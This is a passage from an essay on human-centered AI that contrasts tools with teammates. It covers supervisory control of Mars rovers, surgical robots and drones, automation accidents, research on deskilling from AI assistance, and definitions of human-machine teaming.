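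In *On Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Gloria Andrada questions whether supertools amplify people. She points out that doing more, or doing it more easily, does not always mean that a person's abilities have grown. Sometimes the person has outsourced the ability to a computer and become less flexible without it. She cites growing evidence that satellite navigation does not always have positive effects on people's ability to find their way. A navigation app is one of Shneiderman's supertools and follows his operating rule closely, so a product can satisfy all his interface principles while its users get worse at the underlying skill. Shneiderman lists deskilling among the difficult remaining questions. Andrada also thinks that he overlooks the energy and hardware behind AI, and that he treats self-efficacy (a person's sense of being able to do things) as a universal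 value when some cultures may rank care or sustainability as highly.

Herrmann (2026) raises a different objection in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*. He argues that work on human-centered AI, including the view of AI as a powerful tool, deals mainly with one person at one workspace and mostly neglects the organization around that person. This criticism only partly applies to Shneiderman's book, which has a whole part on safety culture, management and independent oversight. But Herrmann is interested in everyday work, including who discusses the AI's output with whom, who may change the rules, and which tasks people have left once software has taken the rest. The pain-relief device raises all of these questions. Shneiderman gives the patient a trigger and the hospital a control center, but someone still has to decide who watches the screens at night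 and whether that person may overrule the dose.

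## Tele-bots and control centers: automation under human direction

Shneiderman's tele-bots and control centers both depend on supervisory control, which he discussed in 1997 when asked about cockpits and medical systems.

Sheridan and his student William Ferrell developed the idea at MIT in the 1960s, while considering how someone on Earth might operate a mechanical hand on the Moon. A signal takes about 2.6 seconds to get there and back. Ferrell found that people who worked a manipulator through a delay made a small move, then waited to see the result before making the next one. They finished the job, but slowly. Sheridan and Ferrell proposed putting a computer at the far end. The person would send it a subgoal, such as grasping a particular block, and the computer would use its own sensors to carry it out without the delay.

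In his 1992 book *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control*, Sheridan divided the person's part into five steps:

1. Plan: work out the goal, how the machine is likely to behave, and what limits to give it.
2. Instruct (he called it "teach"): turn the plan into commands the computer can execute.
3. Monitor: watch the machine work and check for trouble.
4. Intervene: give new instructions or take over, either because the machine has finished or because something has gone wrong.
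5. Learn: use the record of what happened to plan better next time.

Inside this loop, the computer runs its own much faster loop, sensing and acting many times a second. Shneiderman's three favourite tele-bots differ greatly in how much they use the outer loop.

### Surgeons, drone crews and rover planners

With the da Vinci surgical robot, the surgeon sits at a console near the patient, looks at a magnified three-dimensional picture and moves two hand controllers. Software converts the hand movements into smaller movements of the instruments and filters out tremor. The instruments hold still if the surgeon looks away from the viewer. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his 2022 book, Shneiderman repeats the manufacturer's statement that "Your surgeon performs surgery with Da Vinci". The company has commercial reasons to say so, but the description is accurate, since the surgeon makes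 every cut and stitch. Because the machine never works while the surgeon only watches, the da Vinci is a good example of precise human control but involves hardly any supervisory control, which is control over a machine that acts by itself.

Drones do more by themselves. Shneiderman's examples include hovering, circling at a fixed altitude, returning to the take-off point and following waypoints an operator has picked. The crew of a large military drone such as the Reaper, a pilot and a sensor operator, may sit in Nevada while the aircraft flies over another continent. They choose where it goes and what its cameras look at, and they fire its weapons. This control is one reason the US Air Force adopted the term "remotely piloted". The autopilot keeps the aircraft stable and on course. The satellite link adds a second or two of delay, enough to make landing dangerous, so for years a second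 crew near the runway handled take-offs and landings over a direct radio link. If the satellite link fails, the aircraft flies a route the crew loaded beforehand, which is then the only control they have over it.

NASA's Mars rovers combine automation with human direction. As Shneiderman describes, the rovers steer around obstacles and point their antennas without help, while people on Earth choose destinations, deal with failures and take advantage of unexpected opportunities.

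| | da Vinci | Military drone | Perseverance rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before the operator sees a result | Almost none | A second or two by satellite | Minutes for the signal, usually hours in practice |
| What people command | Every movement of the instruments | Route, cameras, weapons | Destinations, science targets, safety limits and usually waypoints |
| What the machine does itself | Scales movements and removes tremor | Holds height and course, flies a stored route if the link fails | Finds a path between waypoints and adjusts the day's timetable |
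| What happens in trouble | The surgeon stops, or operates by hand | The crew takes over if the link works | The rover stops and waits for Earth |

### A planning day on Mars

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California operates the Mars rovers. A signal takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes to travel one way between Earth and Mars, according to *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* (Buntz, 2026). At the average distance of 225 million kilometres, it takes about 12.5 minutes.

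Nobody can drive Perseverance with a joystick, because a picture of a dangerous rock would take twelve and a half minutes to reach Earth and a command to stop would take as long to go back. The rover's longest one-day drive covered 411.7 metres in about 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). At that average speed, it would travel another 39 metres before the command arrived. Its software looks only about 15 metres ahead, according to Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously*.

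So the team sends a package of instructions for each Martian day, or sol. The work starts in the Martian evening, after the rover has relayed its data through orbiting spacecraft. The team first reviews what happened and what it has to decide. Weekly planning has already determined whether the sol is for drilling, scraping rock or taking pictures, as Mars Daily's *A Day in the Life of a T-DOC* explains. Scientists then choose observations, and engineers run simulations to check which are feasible.

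On a driving day, rover planners study the terrain and sketch a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. They also set limits on what the rover may do. *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility* (2024) lists no-go zones, maximum wheel slip, time limits and caps on motor current. The team locks the plan at a final meeting. In Space Daily's *A Day in the Life of a T-DOC*, the note-taker finishes about six hours after planning began, while colleagues are still preparing the transmission. Their deadline is firm because, according to the US Geological Survey, the rover will wake and listen for its commands the next Martian morning.

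On 12 September 2021, its 200th Martian day, the rover Perseverance drove 8 metres to build a first map of the terrain, then covered the other 167 metres with AutoNav, its self-driving system, according to NASA. AutoNav makes three-dimensional maps from camera images, marks hazards and plots a path between the waypoints. *Proposing new path-planning metrics for operating rovers on Mars* explains that software on earlier rovers would stop the vehicle and report a fault if it found no safe path, and that operators saw the report the following day.

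The people who operate Mars rovers do most of their work in the first two of Sheridan's steps. They monitor after the fact and usually intervene by writing the next plan. For the learning step, rover planners have Caspian, a replay tool that shows why the rover took one path over the alternatives, according to JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars*.

### How much the rover does alone

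On 11 October 2026 the Perseverance rover broke the record for distance driven on another world, reaching 45.22 kilometres. collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) reports that AutoNav assessed the terrain for more than 90 per cent of that distance, compared with about 5 per cent for Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004. The older rovers had to stop about every half metre to plan their next move, whereas Perseverance has a second computer for images and can plan while driving.

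The 90 per cent is a share of distance, so it is a poor measure of how many of the decisions the machine makes. People normally choose the waypoints for the self-driven kilometres too. Perseverance's crossing of a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak in the summer of 2023 shows the split better. The straight-line route, with two stops for science, measured 520 metres. The rover drove 759 metres, and much of the difference came from AutoNav going around rocks that the planners could not see in images from orbit, according to Clarksville Online's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Maximizes Scientific Research on Mars with Autonomous Systems* (2023). The crossing took six driving sols, and a JPL engineer guessed that the older Curiosity rover would have needed about 12 more.

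Activities on Mars often take more or less time than planners expect, and before October 2023 the rover would sit idle if one ended early. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) explains that software called On Board Planner now also adjusts the timetable on the spot. JPL slides describe a gradual rollout. In the first stage, activities could start early or late but had to keep their order. In the second, the planner could add activities when time and energy allowed. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that science productivity rose by more than 10 per cent.

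Most recently, AI did part of the planners' own job. On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along waypoints from Claude, Anthropic's generative AI model. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that the model analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path. Engineers then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables before transmitting them. According to JPL, the AI drew the route without human route planners, but people still supplied the data and ran the checks.

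The two drives make up about 1 per cent of the distance the rover has covered. Buntz reports that engineers estimate the method halves route-planning time, but an estimate from two demonstrations is weak evidence. The accounts of the drives come from the laboratory that ran them and the company that supplied the model, and neither has reported a comparison with human planners on the same ground. Vandi Verma, JPL's chief engineer for robotic operations, writes in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (2026) that the team is exploring generative AI as a way to steer AutoNav.

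### Is it still a tele-bot?

People used to decide the path, the timing and the waypoints, and software now does at least part of each job. Perseverance is autonomous by the Defense Science Board's 2016 definition, because it composes and selects among courses of action to reach a goal. Yet Shneiderman uses the rovers as a model of human control and denies that they are teammates.

The best argument for his label is that people still set the goals and limits, and difficult cases go back to them. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), a roadmap for future missions, notes that engineers on the ground check the robotic arm's movements for collisions before the rover makes them, and that onboard software cannot yet handle most unusual situations. When Opportunity sank into a sand ripple in 2005, freeing it took 39 sols of analysis and commands from Earth.

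Self-driving has also given the planners more choice. Early in the mission, they sent Perseverance around a rugged area called Séítah rather than through it, because they expected AutoNav to make the longer route faster. This supports Shneiderman's claim that automation and human control can increase together, at least when control means being able to get the rover where the scientists want it.

But the label also fits machines that are much more automated. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (2021) describes a workflow for future missions in which scientists, engineers and operators first record their intent, the goals for the next flyby. Such a spacecraft would still be a tele-bot because people would direct it from a distance, even though they commanded few of its actions. The label would clearly not fit a rover that chose its own destinations or changed its own safety limits. Short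 of that, designers of a tele-bot should keep people in charge but can choose how much of the work to automate.

### What a control room adds

Perseverance's operators work across North America, so their shared display is a web application called COCPIT. According to NASA's *COCPIT Mars Perseverance Rover*, they use it to view and change the same activity plan and to check it against the rover's constraints. If someone schedules too much or overloads the battery, the program alerts the planners, Mars Daily reports. The note-taker records what the team decided and why for the next day's team, a human counterpart to the audit trail that Shneiderman wants machines to keep. Some control rooms also have interlocks, which block a dangerous command outright. A railway interlocking, for example, prevents the signaller from setting conflicting routes for two trains.

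Air traffic control adds several layers of oversight. Pilots fly the aircraft, and controllers keep those in their sector apart, normally by five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically in cruise. Software warns a controller when two tracks are converging. A supervisor can split a busy sector between colleagues, and a national center can hold departures on the ground. If these safeguards fail to keep aircraft apart, onboard equipment tells pilots to climb or descend. Independent investigators can later reconstruct the flight from recordings.

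These layers can all fail at once, as they did on the night of 1 July 2002, when two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany and 71 people died. A single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, and maintenance had taken the visual conflict warning and the main telephone line out of service. The controller noticed the danger late and told a Russian airliner to descend. Seconds later, the airliner's on-board equipment instructed its crew to climb, but they obeyed the controller. The other crew followed their own equipment's instruction to descend. International rules now make it clear that pilots must follow the on-board instruction even if a controller contradicts it. In such a conflict, the machine's instruction takes priority over the human supervisor's, much as the airbag in Shneiderman's example acts before anyone can intervene.

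### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a more general weakness of control rooms in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote that designers automate a job because they regard the operator as unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. One of these tasks is watching for faults. Drawing on vigilance research, she argued that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. An alarm helps, but someone still has to notice if the alarm fails.

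The other task left to operators is taking over in an emergency, which requires more skill than normal running because something has already gone wrong. Operators who rarely control a process by hand lose the skill. They also need time to work out what the process is doing, and Bainbridge noted that operators in manually controlled plants came in well before their shift to get a feel for it. She feared that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would lack those skills. Her remedies included regular hands-on practice and simulators. The most successful automation might then need the most spending on training, since its operators would have the least practice.

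Bainbridge's paper draws on process control, aviation and laboratory psychology and reports no new experiment, but it identifies which control rooms to worry about. Rover planners mostly avoid the vigilance problem because they spend hours each day on demanding work, and a stopped rover delays the mission without endangering anyone. The risk is much greater in Shneiderman's hospital center for pain relief, where staff would watch hundreds of devices that nearly always work and one unnoticed failure could kill a patient. The alerts and feedback he recommends cover part of Bainbridge's list but don't preserve skill. Rover planning might develop similar problems if generative AI draws most of the routes, because planners learned to spot bad routes by drawing their own.

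### Patriot, MCAS and Autopilot

Shneiderman cites three sets of fatal accidents as warnings about excessive automation. In the first, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both crew members of a British Tornado and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. A British inquiry found that the Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile. The Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder was probably not working, and the battery lacked its full communications equipment. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

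In the Tornado case, people approved the shot from a control station with displays and alerts, but they could not control much because they had little information beyond the machine's classification. A Defense Science Board task force later described the operating procedure as largely automatic, said the Army had trained crews to trust the software, and recommended more operator involvement. This supports Shneiderman's case for human control. It has little bearing on the teammate metaphor, because the Army treated the battery as a weapon, and someone designing a machine to be a good team player would also have wanted it to show how uncertain its classification was.

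MCAS, the nose-lowering software on the Boeing 737 MAX, followed a fixed rule, so it was not autonomous in the Defense Science Board's sense. On the Lion Air flight in October 2018, the pilots countered it more than 20 times without knowing what it was. By the time of the Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019, Boeing had told airlines about the software. The crew used the override, switching off the electric trim that MCAS relied on, but at their speed the forces were too great for them to turn the backup wheel by hand. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crashes are strong evidence against hidden automation, which advocates of tools and of teammates both oppose. They provide no evidence about how pilots behave toward a machine they regard as a partner, because the Lion Air crew did not know MCAS was there.

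Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed while the driver supervises, so in principle it follows Sheridan's scheme. In May 2016 a Tesla in Florida hit a truck that was crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. Neither he nor the car had braked. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that in 37 minutes of Autopilot use the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds. It blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and the Tesla driver for relying too heavily on the automation, and it criticised Tesla for a design that allowed this. By 2024 the US road safety regulator had linked at least 13 fatal crashes to drivers misusing Autopilot in ways that Tesla could have foreseen.

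Bainbridge would have expected inattention from anyone whose main job was to watch a car drive itself. The case is awkward for Shneiderman because the failure happened under supervisory control, the arrangement he recommends, although this version did too little to keep the driver engaged. The name "Autopilot" probably didn't help, but it is a tool's name for a driving aid. The crashes therefore don't show whether drivers would have paid more or less attention if Tesla had presented the car as a co-driver.

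## Prosthetics, instruments and the amplification of ability

Bainbridge's operators lost their skills because the machine had taken over the work that kept them in practice. The same can happen to someone who uses a supertool alone at a desk, which is a problem for Shneiderman's claim that supertools amplify people. He uses "amplify" alongside "augment", "empower" and "enhance" without clearly distinguishing them. Andrada raised the case of a driver who uses a navigation app and gets worse at finding the way. Whether the app amplifies that driver depends on what "amplify" means.

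An electronic amplifier multiplies a signal, so it makes a quiet guitar loud but produces only hiss if nobody plays. By analogy, a device amplifies a person's ability if the person does the task better with it than without it, and if the result still depends on the person's own ability. The Bloomberg Terminal meets both conditions, because an analyst who understands company accounts gets far more out of it than a beginner does. An elevator is an excellent product, but it meets only the first condition because it replaces climbing and takes a mountaineer and a wheelchair user to the tenth floor at the same speed.

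This definition covers only the time when the device is in use. A device can have three separate effects on a person:

- It can raise performance during use. Researchers measure this by comparing people's results with and without the device.
- It can build a skill that remains without it. To measure this, researchers take the device away and compare its users with people who practised without it.
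- It can replace a skill. Experts may lose an ability they stop exercising, and beginners may never acquire it. The same unaided test reveals this.

One device can have more than one of these effects. A calculator makes arithmetic faster and more accurate, and may weaken mental arithmetic. A flight simulator builds skill but doesn't assist a pilot during a flight. Studies of beginners need a comparison group, because a student who takes a course with AI can learn something but still learn less than they would have without it.

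### Two uses of "prosthesis"

Shneiderman uses "orthotic" and "prosthetic" as praise. An orthotic, such as a knee brace, supports a part of the body that the wearer still has, while a prosthetic, such as an artificial leg, replaces a missing part. Both terms suit his view of technology because the wearer decides where to walk, and people don't regard the device as a colleague or hold it responsible for that decision. Other researchers have extended "prosthesis" to eyeglasses and even the steam shovel, as a prosthesis for muscle.

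In cognitive engineering, which studies how people think and make decisions with technical equipment, "prosthesis" became a term of criticism in the 1980s. The psychologist David Woods and his colleagues applied it to machines whose designers assume that the user is deficient and try to compensate. They preferred to treat the machine as an instrument that a competent person uses to get around limits of time, memory and attention. This usage conflicts less with Shneiderman's than it seems to, because Shneiderman is concerned with who directs the device and Woods with what its designer assumes about the user.

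Woods (1985) set out the reasoning behind the criticism in *Cognitive Technologies*. He described a hypothetical computer consultant modelled on the expert systems of the time, programs that applied rules collected from specialists. The user starts a session, the machine prompts for data, the user fetches them, the machine proposes a solution, and the user accepts or overrides it. Woods argued that this design uses the person as an interface between the machine and the world. When doctors resisted such systems, designers tended to blame the doctors. One proposal Woods quoted would let doctors enter the facts they thought important even if the program ignored those facts.

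Woods warned that people who can only accept or reject a machine's solution may end up rejecting everything, or may stop deciding and accept whatever it proposes. Recognizing a wrong answer also takes expertise, which users no longer practise if the machine solves the problems. He cited an account of circuit-design software that would only do the whole layout itself, and then left five wires unconnected. The engineer who had to finish the job did not know why the program had put anything where it did, and had to rethink the problem from the beginning. Woods also reported that developers of diagnostic systems sometimes dismissed good explanations because a technician who learned from them might leave and compete with the company.

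Woods's alternative was a consultant that gives information to a person who stays in charge. It could criticize the user's plan, warn about side effects, or present the problem in a graphic display that the user manipulates directly, which is close to what Shneiderman was recommending. Woods also set the demanding standard that the person and machine together should do better than either could alone. He called the assumption of user incompetence "almost always unwarranted". His argument drew on mathematical models and studies of people advising other people, and he admitted that very little was known about how well users catch a machine's mistakes.

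### Technicians and an expert system

Two years later, in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) followed technicians through each diagnosis as they used such an expert system, built in the standard way, to find faults in electromechanical equipment. The program chose the tests, and the technicians carried them out and reported what they found.

The design assumed that a technician only had to follow instructions, but the sessions kept departing from the planned path. Some faults were outside the program's competence, and some instructions left out things a technician needed to know. Mistakes could send the program after the wrong fault, and it could not recover by itself. The technicians had to redirect it, which took knowledge of the equipment and a good guess at what the program's steps were meant to establish.

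The successful technicians gathered data but also formed their own hypotheses, judged whether the program's questions were leading anywhere, and redirected it when they were not. They solved more of the problems, and solved them faster, than technicians who only did what the program asked. So the program, which was designed to make up for a lack of expertise, worked best for people who already had some. It amplified their ability in the strict sense, which its designers had not planned.

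The study has two weaknesses as evidence for instruments. The technicians chose how actively to work, so the active ones may already have been better technicians. The study also looked only at a machine built as a prosthesis, while a full test would compare it with one built as an instrument for the same faults.

Some evidence also favours prostheses. In a 1971 study by Elliott and Joyce, high school students with 12 hours of training and a detailed step-by-step troubleshooting guide matched or beat experienced Air Force technicians who used conventional methods. A novice needs little else if the guide covers every fault that comes up. The two studies' results probably differ because of how often cases fell outside the instructions.

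In *Observations from Studying Cognitive Systems in Context*, a keynote address based on his research in cockpits, operating rooms and control centers, Woods (1994) said that practitioners in complex workplaces regularly adapt new machines to whatever the work requires instead of using them as the designers intended. They can do this only if they understand the work well enough to see where the machine falls short.

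### After the AI is switched off

Roth and colleagues did not set out to measure what technicians could do without the program. More recent researchers have, starting with beginners.

In the autumn of 2023, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a field experiment, published in 2025, with nearly a thousand mathematics students at a Turkish high school. They randomly assigned classes to one of three conditions for practice sessions. The first group had the usual textbook and notes. The second also had a chat program based on GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, that answered questions much as ChatGPT did. The third had a tutor built on the same model and instructed to give hints but not the answer. Its instructions also included correct solutions and common mistakes supplied by teachers.

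On the practice problems, students with the plain chat program scored 48 per cent higher than the textbook group, and students with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher. All the students then took an exam on the same material without AI. The plain-chat group scored 17 per cent lower than the textbook group, while the tutor group did about as well as the textbook group. Many students in the plain-chat group had simply asked for the answers, and they did not believe they had learned less.

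This is the best evidence that design matters, because the researchers, not the students, decided who got which program. The result is also disappointing for the tutor, since students who more than doubled their practice scores with it showed no measurable gain after it was taken away. The hints seem to have prevented harm without adding to what the students learned.

One study of experienced doctors gives reason to worry about experts too, although they might be safer because they have already learned the skill. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four centers in Poland that had introduced AI to help detect polyps, growths that can become cancerous. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The software marks suspicious areas on the video while the doctor operates the instrument. The researchers examined only procedures done without AI,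 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous polyp, in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after.

The authors suggested that continuous exposure to AI had made the doctors less focused and less motivated when they worked without it. That is plausible, but the study was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed too. The total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more hurried. The detection rate with AI in the second period was 25.3 per cent, also lower than the unaided rate before. If the doctors had lost skill but the software worked as intended, one would expect the AI-assisted rate to hold up better. A change in workload or patient mix could explain part of both declines.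 The study is a good reason to run a randomized trial, but it doesn't establish that AI made these doctors less skilled.

The evidence on programming is more direct. In research published by Anthropic, which sells an AI coding assistant, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a later quiz, taken without AI, that half averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. People who asked the assistant to explain things did well on the quiz, while those who handed it the whole job did badly.

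A newer study, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), compares 29 student programmers who had AI assistance with 26 who did not. The AI group did better on the tasks but scored lower on a quiz about the work, both immediately afterwards and at a later test. Immediately after the session, 85 per cent of the students without AI could accurately recall a line of their code, against 48 per cent of those with it. At the later test, 41 per cent of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4 per cent of the others.

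On one of the tasks, the students without AI worked for 11.4 minutes on average and the AI group for 5.9. Some of the difference in memory may therefore come from time spent with the code, and AI users who spent the saved minutes studying might catch up. But they would have to choose to do that, and saving time is one of the main reasons people use the assistant.

Studies of other tasks mostly found similar effects, with some exceptions. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which proposes a way to test people after AI assistance, cites randomized experiments by Liu and colleagues in which brief AI help with mathematics and reading left people less persistent and worse at the task immediately afterwards. It also cites Karny and colleagues (2024), who found that AI helped people while they used it but detected neither skill loss nor learning afterwards. According to the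 paper, the programming, mathematics and reading results do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss. They also do not prove that active engagement protects people, because participants chose how to use the assistant.

In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had requested AI help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute on their own, against 3.86 for people who had not requested any. But those who asked for help may have been weaker to begin with, so the researchers also fitted a statistical model that separates initial ability from later change. The raw figures are better evidence for the narrower finding that people's scores while using AI overestimated how well they would do without it.

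That gap matters to anyone who judges people by their output. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a competitive programming practice site that does not enforce any restriction on AI. Yao linked these users to the entrants in two international contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The patterns were consistent with qualifying rounds admitting people who used AI to add to their practice and excluding those who used it as a substitute for practice. Two programmers could therefore produce the same work with AI but differ greatly in what they could do without it. The records are observational, so they can support this account but cannot rule out others.

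### What a design has to do

Losing a skill by relying on a device is a problem when the person still needs that skill. A doctor who is supposed to notice a polyp the software missed has to be good at finding polyps, and a programmer who reviews AI-written code has to understand it. Students also need the skills they are in school to learn. But a phone photographer can safely forget how to set an aperture, because a bad exposure is obvious on the screen and easy to correct. Most people would not miss the ability to do long division.

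A design amplifies people's ability if they do better with it than without it, their own ability still affects the result, and they keep the skills they need to catch its errors and take over from it. A design that claims to teach must also leave people better at the task than ordinary practice would.

The Turkish experiment supports giving beginners hints before answers. Woods's idea of a machine that criticizes the user's own plan is promising for professionals because they have to produce a plan first, but the trials described here did not test it. The obvious precaution for doctors is to work regularly without the device, as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators. All three measures take time, and a customer who wants the answer now may choose a competitor's product.

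Designers also have to measure whether users are gaining skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) accepts that AI reliably improves performance while people are using it, but argues that the general-purpose assistants most students use have no way of tracking whether skill is forming. Dedicated tutoring systems have done this for years by logging each step a student takes and estimating which skills the student has mastered. One such platform reported about 147 studies. But an assistant that handles anything from essays to tax forms has no fixed list of skills to track.

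A machine can strengthen or weaken its user whether it is described as a tool or a teammate. Both programs in the Turkish school were tools by Shneiderman's standards, because students started them, typed what they wanted and could ignore the reply. The two ran on the same model, but one lowered exam scores and the other did not. The polyp detector is nearly an ideal supertool, since it draws attention to a spot on the screen and leaves every decision and movement to the doctor. Woods, by contrast, described the consultant he wanted as functioning "more as a staff member", and a tutor also has a social role.

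Margaryan (2025) argues in *AI is not an agent* that AI is a tool and should stay firmly under human control, but adds that people who accept this must be careful not to become too dependent on their tools.

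## What teaming researchers mean by a teammate

Woods, who wanted a machine consultant that worked like a member of staff, later helped write one of the best-known papers on making a machine a "team player". A team player in this sense can coordinate with people because people can observe, predict and redirect what it does. Researchers in this tradition start from the practical problem that when a machine takes over part of a job, people still have to set its goals, notice when it is in trouble and fit their own work around what it does. A more capable machine takes on harder jobs, so there is more to coordinate.

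Johnson and Vera (2019) argue in *No AI Is an Island* that the more intelligent a technology becomes, the more collaborative skill it needs. They compare this to playing a piece of music as a duet instead of a solo. The notes are the same, but the players have to keep in step with each other, and if either fails, the duet fails.

Johnson and Vera blame a lack of this skill for the troubles of the US Navy's littoral combat ship, which the Navy designed more or less to sail itself. The ship needed about 55 sailors, roughly a third of a frigate's crew. But those sailors trained for 18 months instead of six, the Navy could not use its most junior ranks, and the ship met only about a third of a frigate's mission goals. They had no data on how much effort the designers had put into teaming, and the ship may have fallen short for other reasons. The pattern is common, though. Hoffman, Sarter and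 colleagues (2018), in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, include lower staffing, less training and fewer errors among the benefits people wrongly expect from military automation.

Johnson and Vera also say that the need for teaming always arises as a technology matures, which is harder to defend. In 2019 they pointed out that Tesla had been selling driver assistance for years while Waymo's self-driving cars were not yet a commercial product. Waymo has since sold rides in cars with nobody at the wheel. Its staff still give guidance when a car cannot interpret a scene, so some interdependence remains, but far less than between a driver and a driver-assistance system.

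### Three definitions

In 2007 Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued that robots would fail as teammates. They thought that without humanlike mental models and a sense of self, robots might be untrustworthy and people would reject them. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (McCarthy, 2024), a review of the tool and teammate positions, lists six things Groom and Nass required of a teammate.

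O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues needed a definition to decide which experiments to include in a review of research on mixed teams. They found 76 that met their criteria, which McNeese sets out in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*. A 2021 report on human-AI teaming by a US National Academies committee, chaired by Endsley, gives the third definition. The committee adapted a standard definition of human teams and held that people should have authority over the AI, for ethical and practical reasons.

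| | Groom and Nass | O'Neill and colleagues | National Academies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Shared, and members put the group's needs before their own | Common to the team | Shared and valued |
| Role | Members know and fulfil their roles | The machine has a unique role | Each member has a specific role |
| Interdependence | Members see it as a good thing | Members work interdependently | Members interact and adapt to one another |
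| Further demand | Shared mental models and mutual trust | The machine has a significant degree of agency | People keep authority over the AI |

Groom and Nass's definition is the hardest to meet because several of its requirements concern attitudes. A robot can fill a role, but it is hard to say what would count as a robot valuing its dependence on others. The other two definitions mostly concern the work, so an observer can check whether a machine satisfies them.

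Looser definitions may count simple tools as teammates. In 2023 McCarthy started a forum discussion, *Tools or Teammates?*, among members of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University, who studies human-autonomy teams, defined a teammate as a member of a mixed, interdependent team with a common goal and different roles. Christopher Miller, another human factors researcher, agreed that machines can be teammates but pointed out that a lever also shares a goal with its user and has a different role. He thought machine teammates differ from levers in how complex and independent their behaviour is. The agency requirement of O'Neill and colleagues excludes the lever, but the word "significant" sets no threshold, and a thermostat might be a borderline case.

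McNeese's slides also define an AI teammate as technology that is "independent of human control". Read literally, this excludes any machine that a person can redirect, although other teaming researchers say a team player must be redirectable. The phrase probably means that the machine does its share of the work without step-by-step commands. Still, it makes Shneiderman's suspicion that "teammate" implies less human control understandable.

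### The Basic Compact

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) asked what people do when they coordinate well, then how much of it a machine could do. They found four requirements for good coordination.

The first is a Basic Compact, an often unspoken agreement to work together and prevent coordination from breaking down. Drivers on a highway have one, even though each only wants to get home safely. The compact includes a duty to signal when you are leaving it. For example, a driver who breaks the rules of the road to rush someone to hospital turns on the hazard lights to warn others to stop relying on that driver.

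The second requirement is common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share. Researchers watched an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display, but the brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had seen it, so he called to check. Even with a shared display, he still had to establish that his colleague had the information.

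The other two requirements are mutual predictability and mutual directability. People can plan their own actions only if they can anticipate everyone else's, and they must be able to change what others are doing when conditions change.

The ten challenges apply these requirements to machines. One is for an agent to enter into a compact at all, which at a minimum means warning its teammates before it drops out, for instance when it is about to fail.

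Four more challenges concern mutual understanding. The machine needs an adequate model of what its teammates are doing, has to be predictable, has to show its status and intentions, and has to interpret the signals people give. Airline pilots sometimes wonder what the flight management system is doing, why, and what it will do next, so a team player would show them its current target and the changes it is about to make. It would also notice when a person pauses or speeds up. The paper warns that a machine that keeps adapting to its operator becomes harder to predict, and that the operator may then be reluctant to adapt to it. Shneiderman had raised a similar worry about Maes's agents in 1997.

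Three challenges concern changing the plan. People must be able to direct the machine, for example by limiting what it may do and tightening those limits immediately if it performs badly. The machine must also be able to negotiate about goals, and the planning software must treat every plan as tentative. For example, if a robot cannot finish its part, the software should help the team find another robot that can.

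The last two concern attention and the effort of coordination. When ice builds up on one wing, the autopilot may compensate without alerting the crew until it reaches the limit of its authority. The crew then take over late and unprepared. Simple alarms don't solve this well, because a fixed threshold usually triggers them too early or too late. Coordination also takes time and energy, so a machine should not make its operators do all the adapting.

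The 2004 paper said that no automation "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into the compacts people make with one another. It suggested that future agents might be team members in the way a young child or a novice can be, taking language too literally and missing nuance.

### A rescue robot, subtask by subtask

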